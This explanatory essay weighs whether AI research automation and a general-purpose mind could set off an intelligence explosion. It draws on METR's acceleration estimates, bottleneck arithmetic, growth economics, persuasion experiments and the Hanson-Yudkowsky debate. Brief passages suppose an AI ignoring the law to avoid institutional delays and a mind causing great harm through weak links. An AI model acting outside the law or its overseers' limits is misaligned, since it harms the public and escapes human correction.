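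*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in 2025, argues that AI systems able to handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new models, might set off the explosion that Good described. A software explosion would need only better programs for existing chips, so it would not have to wait for new chips and factories, a delay that sceptics often raise as an objection.

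Even if software alone isn't enough, AI could also improve the design of chips, or the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes these feedback loops, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains how one could pay for itself. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does $20 worth of work in that hour, its owner can spend the profit on more chips. These loops would be slower than a software loop, and they depend partly on materials.

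An explosion also depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build the next, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls a neglected factor. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. The total would never exceed two years, so in theory infinitely many generations would fit. If every generation took at least a month, there could be no more than 24 in two years, however large each improvement was. The paper concludes that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but that progress could still be faster than exponential without it.

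### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. Assuming a return to research of 1, and using their estimate of how the index responds to better software, they found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, or roughly 60% of the strength the loop needed.

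Passing the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. Two of them, who work at the evaluation organisation METR, call the estimate in METR (2026) a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

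Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures the loop's strength as Cunningham and colleagues do, his figure implies that the same 16 points raised productivity by only 30% to 60%.

He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview reached that rate on three-hour tasks in METR's coding tests. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step project without a mistake only about 11% of the time. Agents can catch some of their own errors, but for now people have to catch many of the rest.

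Naam's figures are better evidence against full automation than against acceleration, because an agent that needs ten minutes of correction can still save a researcher three hours. Researchers at OpenAI use agents much more than before. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on them rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from the company and measure how much the agents are used rather than how much they achieve.

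In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure also comes from the company itself, which used its own models to do the rating. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Naam points out that Anthropic recorded no tasks that AI completed entirely by itself. At that time, Anthropic had not found that AI had doubled its rate of progress for a sustained period.

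METR published newer evidence on November 5, 2026. Its researchers had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to staff and internal data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), a little short of double.

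The data came from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

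The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic hasn't released. With public models alone, people could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Naam's September claim that there was no sign of acceleration was therefore reasonable given the public data, but METR's estimate is now evidence against it, at least for one company.

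Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. They said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If taken literally, that doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in a risk report on its models.

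Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI companies have been adding people and computers. The pace would have to keep rising with the number of both held fixed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each advance in AI has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, since its view had changed several times during the investigation.

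Research by AI alone may also run out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves a program to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. METR tested this on a project whose contributors had used 82 improvements to make a small language model train 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

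The evidence on research decisions is more favorable to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's use of AI has grown from writing short pieces of code to writing whole files, and compares Claude's choices during AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This figure also comes from the company itself, but it concerns judgment, which critics often consider AI's weakest research skill.

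The loop might also improve AI at only some kinds of work. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence in every field. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to begin in areas such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly. A system could become far better than people at making AI models cheaper to train and still be no better at planning a Moon landing.

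## How much can thinking achieve without experiments, materials and time?

Even a machine that was better than people at every kind of thinking would have to wait for concrete to set and cells to divide. Thinking was only part of the work behind the bombs and rockets that supporters of the master trick argument credit to it. If the rest of the work takes just as long however clever the thinker is, more thinking might add surprisingly little.

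Kevin Kelly called the opposite belief "thinkism" in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was answering a story that advocates of superintelligence told at the time, in which a smarter-than-human AI solves a hard protein-design problem within hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it has proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly thinks the story confuses intelligence with work.

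Kelly asks readers to imagine that people recognise such an AI on February 12, 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Researchers need experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer simulation of a cell doesn't avoid the delay, since somebody has to check it against real cells. He adds that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

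That last claim probably goes too far, judging by an example in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of some bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They had to find out what it did first, but at least some of the delay was presumably because they lacked the idea rather than the data.

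Kelly's main point, which doesn't depend on the physicists, is that a superhuman AI wouldn't get answers at once. He accepts that it would speed up science and ask questions no person would think of. Kelly (2017) later listed the belief that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence. A shorter restatement, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that imagination and persistence often matter more in science than IQ does. Even if that is true of scientists, it is a weak objection to a general-purpose mind, which would need imagination to do what capable humans do.

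The master trick argument doesn't require instant results. A mind that needed ten years to cure cancer would still be extraordinarily powerful. But a longer delay would make it less valuable, so it matters whether results take a week or a generation.

### Five limits on thinking

Amodei agrees with Kelly on many points. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so economists would say that its returns to pilots are low. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence and asks how much more people could achieve with more or better thinking if everything else stayed fixed. He lists five things that can limit the gain.

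One limit is the speed of the outside world. Bacteria take days or weeks to grow in a dish, experiments on animals can take months, and studies of people can take decades. Scientists often can't run experiments side by side because they need the result of one to design the next.

Missing data also limits what thinking can achieve. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, unless they found a way to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

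Some systems are also too complex to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. It is usually *chaotic*, meaning tiny errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would add only another ten days.

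Human institutions set a fourth limit. Clinical trials have to follow legal rules, people are slow to change their habits, and governments are hard to reform. Amodei says nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but had less effect than they might have, because of regulation or fears he considers misplaced. He assumes that the AI respects the law. An AI that ignored it could avoid some of these delays.

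The last limit is physical law, which no amount of cleverness can change. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases, so only a limited amount of computing can fit into a given space.

Amodei treats only physical law as an absolute limit. He expects the other limits to hold intelligence back severely at first and then to weaken as it finds ways around them. He guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, but he also rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

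### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a share p of the time a project takes is thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table shows what it gives for several kinds of project.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
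|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Making thought 100 times faster instead of 10 barely speeds up a project that is half thinking, but it makes a project that is 99% thinking more than five times faster.

By this formula, even instant thinking would make biology ten times faster only if biologists now spent 90% of their time thinking. They clearly don't, so Amodei's guess depends on AI also shortening the rest of the work.

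The formula applies to one project from start to finish. While a mind waits for cells to grow, it can start a second project, and copies of it can start hundreds more. Each project would still take as long, but more would finish each year if there were enough laboratories. This helps with diseases that have many possible treatments, which researchers can test side by side. It helps less when every step depends on the one before.

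### Why nearly every task is different from every task

Economists have a similar formula for whole economies. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, output comes from many tasks that can't easily replace one another. A restaurant with unlimited vegetables and one cook can serve only as many meals as the cook can prepare. For an economy with just two groups of tasks, the idea looks like this:

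Y = [(1 − p) × H^ρ + p × M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, H is how much people produce of each task they still do, M is how much machines produce of each automated task, and p is the share of tasks that machines do. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one task can replace another. If ρ is 1, tasks replace each other perfectly. If ρ is negative, every task is essential, and total output can't grow without limit unless the amount produced of every task does too.

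With ρ = −1, H = 1 and M = s, this becomes the bottleneck formula. If machines do 90% of tasks infinitely well, total output rises at most tenfold. The limit is a hundredfold at 99% and a thousandfold at 99.9%. At 100% there is no limit, because no human tasks remain to limit output.

Even with nearly complete automation, an economy can grow steadily without exploding. In one economic model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and people concentrate on the fewer and fewer tasks left. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even when they do almost nothing, because the few things they do are essential and scarce.

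Growth could behave very differently if machines did everything, including research. Aghion and colleagues describe the stock of ideas, A, with an equation whose simplest form is

dA/dt = A^(1 + φ)

where dA/dt is how fast new ideas arrive and φ (phi) describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. If φ is positive, growth keeps accelerating and A becomes infinite on a definite date. That date is 1/(φ × g) years away, where g is the growth rate at the start. With g at 2% a year and φ at 0.5, it is 100 years away. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation would stop describing the world before then. If φ is negative, growth slows down even though machines do all the research. Easy discoveries may simply run out, and a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond".

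Much of this depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another. If substitution is a little easier, with ρ at 0, the ceiling disappears. Machines that do 90% of tasks 100 times better then raise output about 63-fold rather than 9-fold, and growth can explode while people still do some of the work. One step in the original proof of this explosive growth was wrong, but Phil Trammell has supplied a correct one.

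Historical evidence supports the economists' assumption. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much more efficient they can become. If software makes up 2% of an economy, the bottleneck formula implies that an unlimited supply of it would make the economy only about 2% bigger.

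In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to American data. They calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last human tasks.

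These forecasts are much less certain than their dates suggest. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its authors estimated which tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". They also consider only two scenarios, one in which AI continues past automation and one in which automation moves at the pace of one unusually fast industry. Someone who expects a machine that can do every human task will reject the first scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that such disagreements over weak links, the tasks that hold back all the others, largely explain why economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do.

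Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects only modest growth from it in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits and bring the risks forward. Doubling an economy's output requires improving nearly every link, but a hacker can do enormous damage by breaking one, such as the financial system. A general-purpose mind might therefore be able to cause great harm long before it could build anything on a comparable scale.

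### What happened in mathematics, biology and software

Mathematicians need little besides thought, so the bottleneck formula predicts large gains from AI in their field. The results of 2026 fit that prediction. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between.

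New results are better evidence than benchmark scores. On October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what the manuscript claims, but they don't have to search the proof for mistakes. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that OpenAI admits the other manuscripts could contain errors.

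Even here, faster thinking creates a new bottleneck in reviewing the results. A mathematician who needed a week to read each manuscript would take about 14 years to read them all. Machine-checked proofs reduce that work, but people still have to decide which results are worth building on.

Laboratory biology is close to the other extreme. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with work that requires manual skill as well as knowledge. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main goal was to complete three linked tasks: growing cells, copying DNA and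 producing a harmless virus of a kind used in research.

Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners learn to handle equipment more easily by watching someone do it.

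The trial doesn't separate thinking from handwork very well, so it is limited evidence for Kelly's claim that knowledge is not enough. The chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and better models might avoid these errors of thinking. The beginners may also have asked poor questions. Only nine people completed the main goal, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the chatbots. No comparable trial with the models of 2026 has appeared, so we can't infer much from this result about how much current systems would help.

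In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude started with the results of years of laboratory work. It may still have contributed a valuable idea, but the announcement would not be evidence of how quickly AI can make discoveries without that work.

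Software falls in between. A programmer can test a change in seconds without special materials, but a finished product needs more than code. In a 2026 study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

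The bottleneck formula can reproduce these numbers. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% increase in releases would mean that coding had originally taken up about 36% of the work. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to publish it. This is only one possible explanation, because developers may also have written more code than they needed. AI could eventually take over the testing, but the downloads suggest a further limit that it can't remove, which is the time people have to try new software.

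### Could better thinking replace experiments?

The bottleneck formula assumes that the amount of work outside thinking stays fixed. Amodei's most important reply is that a better thinker may need less of that work. Scientists who design a first experiment well learn more from it, so they can make the second more precise and perhaps skip the third.

If f is the share of the other work that remains necessary, the formula becomes

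1 / ((1 − p) × f + p/s)

If thinking takes up half of a project and becomes 100 times faster, the original formula gives a speed-up of only about 2. If better planning also cuts the experiments to a fifth, the speed-up is about 9.5. The last part of Amodei's argument therefore depends much more on f than on s.

Clinical trials show how f could fall. Many existing cancer drugs extend life by only a few months, so researchers need large trials to tell a real benefit from luck. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect's size. A drug that worked five times as well would need about 1/25 as many patients, such as 200 instead of 5,000. Amodei points out that regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, much faster than usual, and he thinks even that was too slow. But if a side effect takes five years to appear, a smaller trial won't find it any sooner.

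AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of computation replacing laboratory work. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months, while AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes. But its success depended on learning from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades, and a new field might have no such collection.

Amodei argues more broadly from the history of biology that ability matters more than large-scale experiments. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new measuring or editing technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, and some did so with little money or support. He concludes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

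Repeated success is weaker evidence of ability than Amodei suggests. A scientist who makes one famous discovery finds it easier to get money, equipment and good students, all of which help with the next one. The cheap projects are better evidence, but people remember the few that succeeded and forget many that failed. CRISPR is still a useful example, even if the lack of an idea caused only part of the delay. There may be hundreds of similar opportunities, as he believes, but nobody can count them in advance.

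### Acting through people, money and machines

Kelly says an AI must be embodied in the world to be useful. But a laboratory director may rarely handle equipment and still get a great deal done through other people. Amodei imagines a bodiless AI that orders materials, controls laboratory robots and tells human assistants which experiments to run.

An AI without official authority would have to pay such people or persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI already is. In experiments with 6,923 people in total, participants discussed a political issue by text with either an AI or a human and rated their agreement before and after. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters, including world champions, and 7 for professional canvassers. The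 debaters did not become significantly more persuasive after coaching from the AI that had beaten them.

The researchers then made the AI write at human speed and length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote replies of almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. It also made roughly 37 factual claims per conversation, against 12 when they slowed it down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. So the AI seems to have won by supplying more material. This supports the part of the master trick argument about speed, but it doesn't show that the AI could find arguments no human would think of.

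Persuasion also affected what people did with real money. After a conversation, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the shift in political opinion had fallen from about 13 points to 2. People who had talked to the AI were no more likely to donate when the researchers gave them another chance months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger for several minutes, which few voters would do. Even if an AI could hold millions of such conversations at once, persuading a government to pay for uranium plants or Moon rockets would be much harder than persuading a volunteer to give a few pence.

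Money would reduce an AI's need to persuade people. An AI that earned enough from software or research could rent a laboratory and pay its staff. The staff would still work at human speed, and the cells in their experiments would grow no faster. Paying for a second laboratory would help only when experiments could run side by side.

Machines could remove more of the delay. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that improves itself without limit but still depends on physical tasks. Those tasks hold output back if it can only do more thinking, but output could explode too if it can also invent much better ways to do them. A mind that designed better laboratory robots would make f smaller in every later project. But building the first robots would take time and existing factories, and nobody knows how much faster the later ones could become.

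### Results that look impossible

Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he also thinks AI-assisted medicine might double the human lifespan within a decade or so. His remark therefore needn't mean that a superintelligence would do roughly what human scientists do, only faster. Something can be physically possible and still look impossible to people who don't know how to do it, as building an air conditioner might have looked in 1517.

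Chaos also limits what people can predict much more strictly than what they can achieve. It prevents anyone from forecasting the weather on a particular afternoon next year, but a roof will keep people dry whatever the weather. Engineers often get around limits on prediction this way, by controlling a small part of the world when they can't predict all of it.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* makes a similar argument against Amodei himself. For most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes, the commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed them up or avoid them. Nobody can be, because ruling out every method would require knowing about methods that people haven't invented.

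But the same ignorance means nobody can promise that a way around exists. Some delays may come from poor methods that a better mind would replace within weeks, while others may come from how fast a living body changes. Nobody can check whether a treatment prevents a disease of old age without waiting, unless researchers first find an early sign that reliably predicts who will get it. Amodei considers such signs perhaps the most important missing tool in research on ageing. Confirming for the first time that a sign predicts later disease would require studying people who had already grown old or waiting for others to do so.

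## Is a mind a different kind of thing from electricity, writing or science?

It is easy to argue that a general-purpose mind would be more powerful than bombs or rockets, because each of those does one job. It is harder to argue that it would be more powerful than writing, electricity or science. People have used these to make a huge range of other things, which is the same advantage that supporters of the master trick argument claim for a mind.

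| Invention | How it helps people make other things | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Passes ideas from one person to another | Have the ideas |
| Writing | Preserves knowledge after its owners die | Write it down, read it and understand it |
| Scientific method | Exposes wrong ideas through tests | Think of explanations and ways to test them |
| Markets | Show through prices what is scarce | Decide what to make and what to buy |
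| Electricity | Supplies power wherever there is a wire | Design machines and arrange work around them |
| Computing | Carries out instructions very fast | Work out what the instructions should be |

All the work in the last column takes thought. A general-purpose mind could do that work too, which is a good reason to agree with Bostrom that superintelligence would not be just one more tool.

But a mind can't replace these inventions the way it could replace a tax program. An artificial mind needs electricity to run, and it would learn most of what it knows from writing. Language and markets are also a problem for premise 1, which says that minds designed every technology, because nobody designed either of them. They grew out of what many people did for their own reasons, and language may have made complicated human thought possible.

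### General-purpose technologies

Economists call inventions like electricity *general-purpose technologies*. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for them: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it helps its users invent things of their own. Advances in the technology and in its uses then encourage each other. For example, better electric motors make it worth designing new machine tools, and demand for those tools makes it worth improving the motors.

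Richard Lipsey and colleagues used slightly different criteria in 2005. A general-purpose technology, by their criteria, is a single recognisable technology that comes into wide use, has many different uses and creates many spillovers, meaning effects on people and industries beyond its direct users. Twenty-four technologies in history qualify, including the wheel, the printing press and electricity. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) applies these criteria to large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

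Rogers and Luccioni concluded that language models did not yet qualify as general-purpose technologies. They argued that researchers couldn't agree on what counted as a language model, most industries hardly used them, and it was too early to identify their spillovers.

AI now meets more of the criteria. By 2026, 69% of firms in one survey used it in some way, according to Arpitrage's *AI*. It has many uses, from programming to mathematics, and it is still improving quickly. The objection about definitions seems weak, since electricity covers dynamos, batteries and motors, and economists still count it as one technology. The evidence that AI helps its users invent things is promising but limited. AI has produced new mathematics, but software releases have risen much less than the amount of code. AI's spillovers remain hard to measure.

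The wheel meets the criteria too, so meeting them doesn't make a technology a mind. The economist Zvi Griliches found something closer to a mind in a 1957 study of hybrid corn. To make a hybrid, breeders fertilise each corn plant with its own pollen for several generations, then cross two of the resulting lines. The offspring can yield much more than ordinary corn. But a hybrid that did well in Iowa might do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop different hybrids for different places. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing".

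Farmers in Alabama got good hybrid corn years after farmers in Iowa, although breeders already knew the method. Seed companies started where they expected to sell the most seed, and someone had to cross lines and test the results in local soil. AI that speeds up research is, like hybrid breeding, a method of inventing, but a general-purpose mind would be more like the breeder. It could decide that Alabama needed a hybrid, work out which lines to cross and arrange the trials, though it would still have to wait for the corn to grow.

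### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

Inventors built practical electric generators in the 1870s. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that American factories then took nearly half a century to reorganise to take full advantage of electricity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this gave them almost no measurable gain in productivity.

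The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners no longer had to place machines along a shaft, so they could arrange them in the order of the work. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings and shut down one machine without stopping the rest. But owners had to discover these advantages, train people to use them and often put up a new building, and those whose old factories still made money had little reason to hurry.

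Steam power had also been slow to bring large gains. According to IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain gained little from it before 1830, partly because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy. Factory owners also had to bring workers together under one roof before they could get the full benefit of steam.

Unlike a dynamo, a general-purpose mind could redesign a factory. If it had seen in 1880 that each machine should have its own motor, it might have saved owners decades of trial and error. They would still have needed money for new buildings and a reason to abandon the old ones. Better thinking could therefore have removed some of the delay in David's half century, but not all of it, and nobody knows how much.

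### A firm whose tools improve its tools

Robin Hanson looked for a historical example of tools improving so fast that their owner took over the economy. He wrote about this on a blog in 2008, and Yudkowsky replied. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson imagines a firm called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps most of the improvements to itself. Its staff use better tools to make still better ones until the firm's costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

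His closest real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to think better, then use that improved thinking to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals a system with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

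Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern computers would have changed much. He thinks useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Bursts of mutual improvement also tend to run out, and he counts at most three in history that greatly raised the world's economic growth rate for a sustained period. Competitors can often copy an innovation too. He thinks this became easier over time, so the groups that started farming and industry gained less of a lead over everyone else than earlier winners had. He asks why a small team of AI minds should succeed if UberTool wouldn't.

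Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting text is easier than retyping it, but most of the effort in writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the effort by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%.

The size of each gain matters less than how much it contributes to the next one. Suppose an improvement of size g leads to another that is k times as large, which leads to another k times as large as that, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is

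g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k)

Yudkowsky's example is a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to itself. It gains 20% the first time, another 4% the second and another 0.8% the third. Each gain is k times the previous one, with k equal to 0.2, so the total never passes 25%. If k were 1 or more, the total would have no limit. He thinks a computer mouse has a k far below 1, but he imagines one that adds a point to Engelbart's IQ with every click, which would make Engelbart better at designing the next mouse.

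He also thinks UberTool would depend too much on outsiders. If a firm makes only 1% of the technical progress it uses, becoming 50% better at making progress speeds up its total progress by only 0.5%. In his view, the firm would have a real chance only if its tool "was itself a mind" that could take over more and more of the thinking done outside the firm.

This explains why an artificial mind might succeed where Engelbart failed, but the same arithmetic applies to AI companies. A company that buys its chips, electricity and laboratory results from others can't speed up most of its progress by itself, however good its software is. Copies of an artificial mind might supply the thousands of small insights Hanson has in mind. But many of these insights come from watching customers use a product, so the copies would need customers.

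### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power. They attribute human power to better tools and knowledge rather than better brains, as do those who explain it by culture. They conclude that a powerful AI should be compared with people who have AI tools.

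Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say its benefits and dangers come from how people deploy it, and that a long series of steps separates a new ability from an effect on society. Jotwell illustrates the steps with legal work. Building a better language model is *invention*, turning it into a tool for legal research is *innovation*, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is *diffusion*. Narayanan and Kapoor also divide diffusion into early use by individuals and later changes to organisations and laws.

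Each step has its own speed limit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out a version of their view in which developers also need feedback from later steps to make progress on earlier ones. Work on Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, goes back 20 years. Developers can't discover everything a car will meet on the road by improving its software in a laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why more capable AI might not remove these limits. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. Earlier software has already made many of the easy improvements to office work, so the tasks AI speeds up may not be the ones causing the delay. Competition can also waste the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer and better arguments, each has to spend more to keep up, and the court may still reach the same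 decision.

They also warn that having access to a technology is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added its "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Surveys found that 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures show that people had been slow to change their habits, but they are too old to be much use for judging adoption in 2026.

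Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have tools, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers excel at chess because enormous amounts of calculation help, but they think few real tasks are like that. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that modern forecasters rely on data, training and software, and that better AI will improve those too.

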